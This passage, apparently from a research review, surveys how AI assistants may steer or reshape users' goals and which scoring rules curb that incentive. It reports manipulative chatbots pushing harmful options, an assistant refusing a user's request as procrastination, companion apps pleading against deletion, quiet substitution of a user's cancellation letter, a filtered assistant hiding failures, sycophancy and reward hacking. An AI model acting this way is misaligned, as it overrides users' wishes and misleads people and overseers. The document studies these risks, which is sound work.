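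The coaching gives the user's reactions a second way to influence training. If a remark about crowds left the simulated traveller relieved and agreeable, the coach might describe the remark as good anticipation of the traveller's needs, even though it earned no task reward. The design allows this, but the reported scores don't show whether it happened.

The set-ups compare as follows.

| Training set-up | The simulated user's goal | What the reward depends on | Could changing the goal raise it? |
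|---|---|---|---|
| Booking assistance, 2024 | Appears in the conversation and can shift | The user's rating of each reply | Yes |
| Action advice, 2024 | Undecided at the start | The user's ratings, including after the decision | Yes, by design |
| Judges who see a written goal | Fixed | Scores for the whole conversation | Only if the judges overlook the written goal |
| The simulated user's own ratings | Fixed in writing | The average rating of all replies | Possibly, if the ratings drift |
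| Task reward with coaching | Fixed task, sometimes shifting demands | The task result and notes on the user's reactions | Possibly, through the notes |

### What a fixed goal cannot reveal

If a developer trains a booking assistant only with simulated travellers who never abandon their original weekend, remarks about crowds never change their minds, so training doesn't reinforce such remarks. This is a safeguard during training, but an assistant that had already learned to steer users, perhaps from earlier training on human ratings, would also fail to sway these travellers. A test that looked only at outcomes couldn't distinguish it from an assistant that never steers. The difference would appear once real travellers, who can change their minds, started using it. If the developer then kept training on their reactions, as Cursor does with its coding model, training could begin to reinforce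 the habit.

The usual way of improving user simulators may make it harder to see when an assistant reshapes a user's goal. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) train a simulated user, UserLM-2.0, to convey every part of a written goal. It earns more reward for each part it mentions. It gains 0.2 points if it ends the conversation after mentioning them all and loses 0.2 if it ends sooner. A simulated traveller who gave up on the hard weekend and ended the conversation before explaining about the wedding would earn less for the parts mentioned and also lose the 0.2 points.

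This is sensible for measuring helpfulness, since a simulated user who forgets half of the task makes a good assistant look bad. UserLM-2.0 produced usable conversations for 46.2% of goals, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. But the training also removes the behaviour that a study of steering would need to observe. Another part of the reward partly offsets this by favouring conversations that a detector can't tell from real ones. If real users sometimes give in, simulated users get some reward for giving in too, though only as far as the written goal allows.

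Simulated users can also be too easy to please. On τ-bench, Phan and colleagues found that a GPT-5.5 assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people but in more than 82% when leading commercial models played the customer. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-playing model. It earned higher rewards from that model, but 283 human participants preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. Training with a simulator built from real users' messages raised this to 58.1%.

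This result affects how to interpret the 2024 experiment, which also used role-playing models as users. An assistant that learned to please a role-playing Llama may have learned tricks that would fail on people. Hiding an error might transfer to people better than arguing someone out of a holiday, because the user only has to miss something and doesn't have to be persuaded. This remains a guess, since Suh and colleagues measured general preference and not manipulation.

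A direct test would need simulated users whose goals respond to the assistant about as much as real people's do. Researchers could record each user's goal before the conversation and ask for it again at the end, outside the assistant's view. They could then train one assistant to meet the original goal and another to meet the final one, and compare how often each changes users' goals. Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison with users who can't be persuaded would then separate learned steering from the ordinary effects of conversation. The hardest part would be deciding how persuadable to make the users. Users who give in too easily would make the result a product of the experiment's design, as partly happened with action advice, while the experiment couldn't detect any steering if users never gave in. Setting a realistic level would require measurements of how much assistants change real people's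 goals.

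## Evidence from deployed assistants and their users

The designer of a simulated traveller decides how persuadable it is, so researchers have to study real people to learn how much assistants influence them. Two questions matter in each study: whether users' goals changed, and whether the scoring rewarded that change. Most of the available studies address only one of them.

### Agents instructed to steer

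In one randomized experiment, 233 adults talked through everyday decisions with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half faced financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and the rest faced emotional ones, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Each person worked through three scenarios, each with a ready-made request and four options. One option suited the request best, and the other three would do some harm, for instance by exceeding the budget or tying the buyer to a subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the chatbot for at least ten turns.

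The researchers told a neutral version of the chatbot to act in the user's interest. They told a manipulative version to secretly push one of the harmful options. Its prompt offered 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and nothing for the best choice. A third version had the same aim plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

People switched from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another, in 61.4% of financial decisions with the manipulative version and 28.3% with the neutral version. For emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. The list of tactics made no clear difference.

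These agents steered people because their instructions told them to. The points were only mentioned in the prompt and were not used to train the model, so the experiment measures how susceptible people are and can't show that an outcome score would produce such an agent. It does suggest that ratings might fail to detect one, because participants gave all three versions similar marks for being personalized, sound and informative. In the financial scenarios, signs of influence were mentioned by 13.2% of participants who met the manipulative version, 28.9% of those who met the version with the list of tactics, and none who met the neutral version. In the emotional scenarios, the versions did not differ significantly on this measure.

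The decisions were hypothetical, and someone else had written the request, so participants had little reason to defend it. A traveller with a sister's wedding to attend would presumably be harder to persuade than someone choosing an unbranded fitness tracker for an imaginary buyer. The neutral version's 28.3% also shows why other studies need a control group. Without one, a researcher who compared choices before and after a conversation would have attributed much ordinary wavering to the manipulative prompt.

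### A shift that fades by the next task

An assistant can also influence people when its instructions forbid it to take sides. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to advise strangers facing real dilemmas. In each of three rounds, participants wrote advice on a new dilemma and then filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. In the second round only, most of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice, while a control group read a fixed list of considerations produced by the same three models. The models were instructed to act as thinking partners and not to recommend a decision, and their instructions named no values.

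Talking to any of the three models shifted people's priorities toward what the questionnaire's theory calls personal focus, meaning values that serve a person's own interests rather than values that govern relations with others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) compared with the control group. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without a model.

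The control group also read AI-generated arguments, so the shift must come from something about the conversation and not merely from reading them. But no score rewarded the shift, and nothing suggests it made anyone's goals easier to meet. It could be a side effect, like the changes in the field experiments on social media feeds.

A temporary shift in values can still affect scores, because many decisions happen during the conversation. Suppose a traveller is choosing between the wedding weekend and a quieter one that would suit them better. If ten minutes with an assistant makes them value their own convenience slightly more, they may book the quiet weekend and return to their old priorities that evening. This would count as a success if scored when the conversation ends, but might not if scored a week later. Asking users what they thought of the assistant wouldn't identify those affected,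 since Rahman and colleagues found that participants' opinions of the model did not predict how far their values had shifted.

### Who writes the requirements

An assistant can shape people's goals without changing their values, because people often arrive with half-formed goals. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the missing detail the assistant supplies. Their system, CoTrace, splits a goal into a desired outcome, such as a full-day itinerary for Manhattan, and the requirements for that outcome, such as a rest stop after lunch. It then uses language models to trace each requirement back through the conversation and identify who introduced it and what prompted them to.

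The analysis covered 638 real conversations from four chat platforms, on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The assistants accounted for 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task. They rarely chose the overall outcome, but they supplied many of the details. In a comparison across three tasks, chat assistants introduced 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. More autonomous agents introduced between 5% and 18%.

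Assistants also influenced requirements that users added themselves. In a small sample of these, 60% came after a draft or similar output from the assistant made the user notice what else they wanted. People seem to judge this process poorly. When 10 participants saw an analysis of their own conversations, their estimates of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale.

None of this shows that the assistants replaced anyone's goals. Somebody who asks for a day in Manhattan may well have wanted the rest stop already, and CoTrace has no record of what they would have asked for without help. But the assistant's additions matter for any grader that judges the result against the final list of requirements, because the assistant wrote part of that list. Kim and colleagues also found that the assistants tended to add technical constraints and correctness checks, while users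 contributed broader aims. The simpler explanation is that turning a vague request into working code requires such details, whatever the score, though the pattern also looks a little like the drift toward checkable goals that some scores reward.

### Holding users to what they used to want

Assistants increasingly remember earlier conversations, which creates the opposite risk, that an assistant won't adjust when the user changes their mind. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls it "relational schema lock-in" when an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override the user's current instruction without permission. Alice gave permission when she asked her assistant in advance to refuse her later requests for fast food, so a refusal would not count as lock-in.

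Yang first searched forums and app reviews and kept 118 public reports of AI systems that invoked past conversations or interfered with what a user wanted. In one, a user asked for a last image prompt. The assistant listed the pictures the user had already tried that day, pointed out that several earlier attempts had also been "final", and declined to help with what it called procrastination. In others, companion apps begged users not to delete them. Yang notes that incentives to retain customers may have contributed to this. If so, a business measure rewarded resistance to users' wishes. Because the search looked for complaints, the reports can't show how common these behaviors are.

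Yang then reproduced the conflict with six models. The models generally kept the position that the earlier conversation supported, but differed in whether they acted on it. Some openly resisted the new instruction, while others carried out the task and changed what they produced.

An experiment with 360 participants compared the effects of these two responses. Participants were instructed to cancel something, but in the substitution condition the assistant wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead. Three quarters of participants sent that letter, including 11 who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. Those 11 had kept their goal but sent a letter that didn't match it. Others may have come to prefer a suspension or simply accepted the letter they were given. Because the experiment supplied both the history and the instruction, even a real change of mind would be weak evidence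 about how people treat their own goals.

Open resistance made people less likely to finish the task, though the letters they did send followed the instruction. Substitution barely changed the completion rate. A score that counted completed tasks would therefore rank the assistant that quietly altered the letter above the one that objected, even though objecting at least lets the user know there is a disagreement. The filtered booking assistant in the training experiments developed under similar pressure, because its score fell when it admitted the problem but not when it responded less visibly.

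### A week of ordinary conversations

The largest study of influence in everyday use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic. The paper defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values.

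They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince this person that the land is only degraded scrub, pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position. The second is the closest to goal reshaping.

A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has potential for distorted value judgements if the user hands moral questions over to the assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard with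 only four levels.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two kinds were less common, each appearing in at least 0.01%. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

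Users led most of these conversations. When beliefs were at stake, the most common pattern was that a user offered a suspicion or a grand claim, the assistant confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. When values were at stake, users almost always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?" These conversations resemble the therapy-talk setting in the training experiments more than the booking setting. The assistant mostly strengthened views that users brought to it, and the study doesn't describe a pattern of the assistant moving users toward goals that were easier to satisfy.

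The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as expressions of regret or actions based on a false belief. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the assistant, then wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements.

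That last result provides little evidence about whether assistants change people's values. The method can detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognizes it and says so in the same conversation. A traveller whose priorities had changed without their noticing would have nothing to report, and one who noticed a month later would probably not return to the old conversation to complain. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

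### Ratings before and after regret

The same team analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions all received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Training on these ratings could therefore favour conversations that put users' judgement at risk.

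When there were signs of actual harm, ratings varied with the type of harm. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average, which suggests that those users hadn't noticed. Conversations with signs of distorted value judgements or actions scored well below average. Unlike the December sample, the rated data did contain some distorted value judgements. Part of the difference in ratings comes from the method, since the researchers often identified the value and action cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. Still, the difference fits the case of the traveller who gives a high rating in the evening and learns at the airport that there is no booking, or a user who thinks a drafted message is excellent until the other person replies.

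The comparison can't show that users preferred the harmful part of a conversation, because each rating applied to the whole exchange and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Someone in distress might be grateful for any patient reply. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially from around June 2025, but the people who leave ratings may have changed over that time. The rise was too gradual for new model releases alone to explain it.

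### What a trained preference model favours

Developers often use the predictions of a preference model (a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers) instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would favour disempowering answers.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user seemed to invite a disempowering answer, for example by asking what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then gave 32 answers to each of the 360 conversations most likely to produce one. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose the best answer from sets of increasing size. Choosing from more answers applies stronger pressure toward whatever the preference model rewards, much as longer training would. If the preference model rewarded disempowerment, it would choose disempowering answers more often as the sets grew.

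The share neither rose nor fell substantially. On these prompts, the preference model gave no strong incentive to disempower users, although the raw ratings might have suggested one. It also gave no strong incentive to avoid disempowering them, so a model that already did this could continue throughout training. The prompts were synthetic and deliberately difficult, and the grader was noisy. When the assistant added a phrase such as "but you know best", the grader sometimes accepted advice it would otherwise have flagged.

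The test also scored only single answers to a final message, so it can't show whether this preference model would reward an assistant for gradually changing a user's wishes over a long conversation.

### Two scores used on live customers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had been trained with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become markedly sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

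Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in small live tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve the release tracked sycophancy. This is strong evidence that training on a plausible score can make a widely used assistant worse in a way that the same kind of score doesn't detect. However, the diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and several changes happened at once. OpenAI didn't report whether users' goals had changed. An assistant that urges someone to act on an impulse may alter what they do next, but often the person already had the impulse.

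Customer-service companies score conversations differently. Under Intercom's definition of a resolution, described earlier, a conversation usually counts as resolved even if the customer silently gives up. Suppose a traveller can't book the weekend they want. If the assistant says so plainly and offers a human agent, the traveller will often accept, and the conversation won't count as resolved. If the assistant instead remarks on how pleasant the following weekend would be, the traveller may leave to think about it. If they don't reply, the conversation counts as resolved, whether or not the remark changed their mind. Intercom has published no measurement of how often customers change their goals, and its definition doesn't require one.

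### When a better assistant gets harder requests

In live tests, users decide what to ask next after seeing how well the assistant has done. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows with a worked example that this can make the better of two models look worse. The example is theoretical and uses no data from real users.

Suppose two models each help 100 people write a routine email, and each produces a usable draft 90% of the time. The first model's drafts are mostly generic, while the second's are mostly excellent. People who get an excellent draft trust the model with a difficult email next, people who get a generic one ask for another routine email, and people who get an unusable one leave. The first model writes a usable difficult email 30% of the time, and the second does so 70% of the time.

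| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests in the second turn | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult requests in the second turn | 10 | 80 |
| Usable drafts in the second turn | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average over both turns | 86.65% | 81.1% |

The second model is at least as good as the first on every kind of email, and its users end up with 56 usable drafts of difficult emails instead of 3. Yet a company that ran a live test and counted usable drafts would keep the first model. Testing both models on the same fixed set of requests would avoid this mistake.

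In this example, users' requests change without any persuasion. The first model keeps its users' ambitions low by never impressing them, which raises its success rate. Li points out that the same mechanism allows reward hacking, since a model can raise its overall success rate by steering users toward easier prompts without getting better at any of them. A company that selects models by their success rates with live users could favour this steering even if the models were trained on a fixed set of goals. To find out whether it does, the company would have to report both what users asked for and how often they got it.

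### Where the evidence fails to meet

The experiment with manipulative agents found that people were susceptible to manipulation, the study of value priorities found that a neutral conversation influenced people, and the ratings of Claude.ai conversations showed that a score can favour risky ones. None of these studies tracked users' goals while an assistant was trained on a score that rewarded changing those goals.

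Sharma and colleagues provide the closest evidence from users. In their rated data, conversations in which users adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up than average, which links a change in the user to a better score. But the change was in beliefs, not goals, and the study doesn't show that training on those ratings caused the assistant's behaviour. OpenAI's account does make that link to training, but it doesn't record what users wanted before and after they talked to the model.

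The two accounts concern different assistants and different users, so combining them would not close the gap in the evidence. The people whose ratings change a model may also differ from the people it later influences. Averaging ratings or goal changes over all users could miss a group as small as the exploitable 2% in the training experiments.

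## Scoring rules that reduce the incentive, and their costs

A designer can change a scoring rule before anyone has measured how often assistants steer real users. It is hard to find a rule that discourages steering but still lets the assistant tell people things that change their plans. Two versions of the traveller's booking are a useful test of whether a rule does both.

In the discouraged trip, seats remain for the hard weekend, and the assistant could book one with probability 0.3. It dwells on the crowds, and half of all travellers switch to the easy weekend, which it can book with probability 0.9. In the sold-out trip, no seats remain for the hard weekend, the assistant truthfully says so, and the traveller picks the easy weekend. A good rule would lower the assistant's score for dwelling on the crowds and raise it for saying truthfully that the hard weekend is sold out. Scoring on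 the final goal raises the score in both cases, from 0.30 to 0.60 in the discouraged trip and from 0 to 0.90 in the sold-out trip.

### A goal recorded before the assistant speaks

The simplest fix is to record the traveller's goal before the assistant's first message and score the booking against that record, as τ-bench does. Discouraging the feasible trip then halves the expected score, as in the earlier calculation, and the sold-out trip scores 0 whatever the assistant does. If long conversations also lose points, the assistant scores higher by saying nothing about the sold-out weekend.

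Scoring against the record also works badly for users who change their goals for good reasons, such as a traveller whose sister moves her wedding. A designer could let users revise the record at any time, but this amounts to scoring on the final goal again, because a traveller whom the assistant has talked into the easy weekend will also revise the record.

A fuller record does better because it separates the two trips. Suppose the traveller says at the start that the wedding weekend is worth 1 and any other weekend with the family is worth 0.2 (invented figures). Discouraging the trip then scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.24, below the 0.30 for leaving the traveller alone. Reporting that the weekend has sold out scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, compared with 0 for silence.

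If the fallback is worth more than a third of the first choice, booking the easy weekend scores higher than trying only for the hard one. Trying the hard weekend first and offering the easy one if the search fails scores higher still. With a fallback worth 0.8, that order scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.80, compared with 0.72 for skipping the hard weekend. A modest penalty for slow searches would cancel this small advantage.

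The drawback is that travellers would have to fill in a long form. They would have to rank outcomes they have never thought about, before knowing which ones will matter, and whoever writes the form would decide which fallbacks to list. The form could never cover every good reason to change a plan.

### Predicting the original traveller's verdict

The proposal by Everitt and colleagues, described earlier for news feeds, could avoid the need for the form. It rewards a system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. For a booking assistant, the model would predict how satisfied the traveller would have been with the finished booking if they had never talked to the assistant. This prediction could cover wishes that nobody wrote down, such as not landing after the last train has gone.

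To keep the assistant's influence out of the model's training data, a company could adapt the single-post test that Carey and colleagues suggest for feeds. It would show travellers a finished booking, with no conversation beforehand, and ask them to rate it. Someone who wanted the wedding weekend would give a booking for the easier weekend a low rating, so steering travellers toward the easier weekend wouldn't raise the assistant's score.

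In the sold-out trip, a model given only the opening request predicts the same low rating, and the honest report scores almost nothing. If the model is also given the fact that no seats remained, and was trained on ratings from travellers who knew this about their own trips, it should predict a higher rating. Its predictions for the two trips then differ because they reflect the facts, but not the assistant's interpretation of them. The facts have to come from the airline's database, because an assistant that supplied them itself could score well by reporting that a flight with empty seats was full.

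### Cutting the path through the traveller's wishes

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats this repair as one case of a more general method. It divides the state of the world into a robust part, $S$, and a delicate part, $Z$. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since there may be no ethical ranking of them on which to base a reward. In the booking case, seats and tickets are robust and the traveller's wishes are delicate.

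An action can raise an ordinary assistant's score along several causal paths. Searching another airline raises it by finding a seat, and a remark about crowds raises it by changing what the traveller wants. A path-specific objective counts only effects that don't pass through $Z$. In the causal diagram, it removes the arrows from the assistant's actions to the traveller's later wishes. It also removes the arrows from the robust state to those wishes, because the assistant could otherwise change the traveller's mind indirectly, for example by letting the seats run out. Up to a constant, the objective is then

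$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

Here $a$ is the action being considered, $\pi$ is the policy the assistant expects to follow afterwards, and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the course the traveller's wishes would have taken after some default action $\bar a$. The assistant evaluates its actual behaviour by the wishes the traveller would have had in an imagined conversation where it took $\bar a$ instead.

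Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to specify those wishes. The designer can simulate them under a trusted default policy, apply a rule for how such wishes usually change, or hold them fixed at their current value. Simulation is the most principled method and the hardest to build. With any of these methods, the imagined wishes must not depend on the assistant's action, even indirectly. Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual repair of reward learning uses the same idea.

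If the designer holds the traveller's wishes fixed, the assistant gains nothing by changing the traveller's mind, whether with remarks about crowds or a report that the hard weekend has sold out. Suppose the designer instead scores the booking by what the traveller would want under a default policy of neutrally reporting what is available. This imagined traveller wants the hard weekend unless it has sold out, so booking the easy one scores well only when the hard one is unavailable. But the imagined traveller hears the report whether or not the real one does. The assistant would score just as well if it booked the easy weekend without explanation, so the designer needs a separate rule requiring it to tell the traveller that the hard one has sold out.

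The objective is also hard to estimate. Experiments cannot identify it for effects that take more than one step, because no real conversation combines one action's effect on the booking with another action's effect on the traveller. A simulation can combine them, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the simulation models the traveller.

### An ice-cream cone and a news feed

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem in which an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets 10. A path-specific agent, with the person's position as the delicate state, plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it takes the long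 route and gets 1.

In another version, 10% of the agent's actions are random, so it sometimes barges by accident. It then takes the short route, since the person is already out of the way, and averages 1.43. If a traveller changed plans for their own reasons, a booking assistant that worked like this would book the new weekend, whereas one tied to the opening goal would not. The first assistant would also take advantage of a change it had caused by accident.

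The second test used Krueger and colleagues' toy news feed, with user preferences as the delicate state and loyalty to the feed as a robust one. When the outer training loop compared the learners, it scored each as if its recommendations had not affected preferences. All three ways of filling in the preferences slowed the drift in preferences, and the simulated policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, moving learners between environments, slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it improved accuracy and produced more drift.

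Preferences still changed under every method, because removing the incentive to change them does not remove side effects. The simulated users come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing the same topics.

The method is safe only if the delicate state is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand influence from many directions. Travel plans may be less stable. An assistant that lists weekends by price could lead many people to choose the cheapest one, even if it has no incentive to change their plans. Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, though a single case of harm from an action not aimed at it is enough to show that it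 isn't.

### Judging by a different version of the traveller

Another approach is to change which version of the user judges the assistant. Carroll and colleagues define a natural-shifts reward, which uses the versions that would have existed had the assistant done nothing, weighted by their probability:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right].$$

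The natural-shift penalty for recommenders used a similar baseline. The rule works well for the sold-out trip if travellers searching alone would soon have learned that it was sold out and switched, because the assistant then earns credit for an easy booking. In the case of the discouraged trip, the assistant earns little by steering travellers, because most would have kept their plan if left alone.

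The weights cause the problem. Suppose a share $n$ of travellers would have moved to the easy weekend by themselves even though seats remained on the hard one. A booking attempt for the hard weekend is worth $0.3(1-n)$ and one for the easy weekend $0.9n$, so the easy one scores higher once $n$ exceeds a quarter. If the assistant needs the traveller's consent to book, it then has a reason to persuade the rest to switch. People's goals can also change for the worse without the assistant, and the rule gives no credit for helping someone do better than they would have done alone. The rule also fails for Derek. He would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the assistant, so the rule would still push him into poetry, the life he comes to dislike.

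Carroll and colleagues' constrained reward forbids influence outright. It maximizes the real-time reward defined earlier, but only among policies that leave the probabilities of every course of change as they were:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{\text{real-time}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Here $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of the user's states. The constraint rules out the remarks about crowds. It also rules out the sold-out report if the traveller would otherwise have found out a day later, because the timing of the change is part of the sequence. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under this constraint.

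The constraint can also miss some steering. Suppose travellers start undecided, half would settle on each weekend on their own, and each weekend is equally likely to be the one with seats. An assistant that talks everyone into whichever weekend has seats leaves the overall probability of choosing each weekend unchanged.

Privileged reward scores everything by one chosen version of the user, $\theta^*$:

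$$\max_\pi\; V_{\theta^*}(\pi).$$

As before, $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can be expected to earn when version $\theta$ judges every step.

A natural choice for $\theta^*$ is the traveller with correct beliefs, an option Carroll and colleagues mention when discussing how to stop assistants from gaining by deception. A traveller who knows about the remaining seats and the crowds still wants to go to the wedding, while one who knows that the weekend has sold out wants the other weekend. Scoring by this traveller's preferences gives the right result for both trips and no credit for an invented strike.

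But someone still has to work out what that traveller would want. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to do this and doubt both. One is to correct people's actual feedback for their errors, but earlier proofs show that no method can in general separate a person's biases from their goals. The other is to put people in a position to judge perfectly, which on one philosophical account would require omniscience. A designer can instead supply only the facts about seats and prices, which is enough for a simple booking but not for judging whether a stressed person should leave a job. The rule can also repeat the problem with Derek if the chosen version of him is the one who wants to be a poet.

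Grading each step has a similar drawback. A grader who can see the search results can mark down a remark about crowds when seats are still available and reward an honest report that they are gone. But the grader has to know which steps are good. They could pass the reply about monkeys in Bali because it looks considerate, and fail the cabin upgrade in τ²-bench because nobody foresaw it.

### A veto for every version of the user

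Instead of choosing one version of the user, a designer can require all of them to agree. A policy is unambiguously desirable, in Carroll and colleagues' terms, if every version of the user that could occur rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one where switching to any other would help one version of the user only by making another worse off. The rule allows influence as long as every version would accept the result.

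Inaction is the only policy that passes for Bob, because any policy that might show him conspiracy content is worse than inaction for his natural self. For the same reason, the personal trainer cannot try to get Diana to exercise.

The booking assistant can also get stuck doing nothing. Suppose a wanted trip is worth 1, an unwanted one −1 and no trip 0. Trying for the hard weekend is worth 0.3 to the traveller who wants it and −0.3 to the version of the traveller who could have been persuaded to want the easy one. Trying for the easy weekend is worth −0.9 to the first and 0.9 to the second. Any plan that is better than nothing for one version is worse than nothing for the other. Because the rule counts every version that some policy could produce, the persuaded traveller's preferences can rule out a plan even if the assistant never persuades anybody. A more persuasive assistant therefore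 tends to have more versions to satisfy and fewer permitted actions.

The rule can be too lenient when the versions of the traveller disagree less. Suppose the original traveller values the easy weekend at 0.2 and no trip at 0. Steering them onto the easy weekend is then worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to them, and more to the persuaded traveller. The rule permits the easy booking in both trips because it compares the assistant with inaction, not with an honest attempt at the hard weekend. The result changes if "inaction" means that the traveller searches alone and finds a seat one time in five. Inaction is then worth 0.20 to the original traveller in the discouraged trip and 0 in the sold-out trip, so the rule forbids steering and allows the honest switch.

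Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers might reconsider building the system. That advice is reasonable for an app that spreads conspiracy theories, but less so for one that books flights.

### Asking users how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to all fixes that rely only on causal analysis. Some people welcome the changes a recommender makes to their preferences, and a causal diagram doesn't show who they are. Identifying them requires knowing what people want their own preferences to be.

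A meta-preference is a preference about a preference. For example, someone may enjoy a guilty pleasure but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. The preference-change preferences described earlier are also relevant. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system which can predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who has watched several 1970s musicals could then say whether this reflects a taste they want to keep.

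Unlike the other rules, this one lets users decide which remarks the assistant may make. A traveller might say, "Tell me if something is impossible, but don't argue with me about dates." That instruction allows the sold-out report and forbids the remarks about crowds. Another traveller, who hates crowds, might ask for those same remarks.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that the system might change these meta-preferences too. It could first persuade someone to accept being influenced, then change their other preferences with their consent. Ashton and Franklin consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, since a nearby burger restaurant can change what a person wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But an illness can change both kinds of preference, and nobody knows how easily a recommender could do the same.

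Recording meta-preferences before the assistant speaks would protect them in the same way as recording an opening goal, with the same risk of holding people to wishes they have outgrown. If the assistant instead asks for consent during the conversation, its wording can influence the answer, as in "Shall I save you some trouble by suggesting other dates?" A system that asked before every message that might change someone's mind would also be exhausting to use.

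### Scoring the outcome weeks later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose changing when the user judges the outcome. They argue that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode that is optimized and evaluated for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. They are concerned with advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions, and consider immediate preference a reasonable target for coding, summaries and other productivity tasks. Their proposal therefore applies more to a dispute about whether to attend a sister's wedding than to the booking.

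The mode would measure delayed outcomes such as regret and progress toward goals, through voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later. Researchers could use existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, to evaluate it. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal:

- The cheapest scores single replies for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty.
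- A costlier one trains a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its early part.
- The most expensive compares whole conversations by their results, preferring those that end in clarity to those that end in "I wish I'd seen it sooner."

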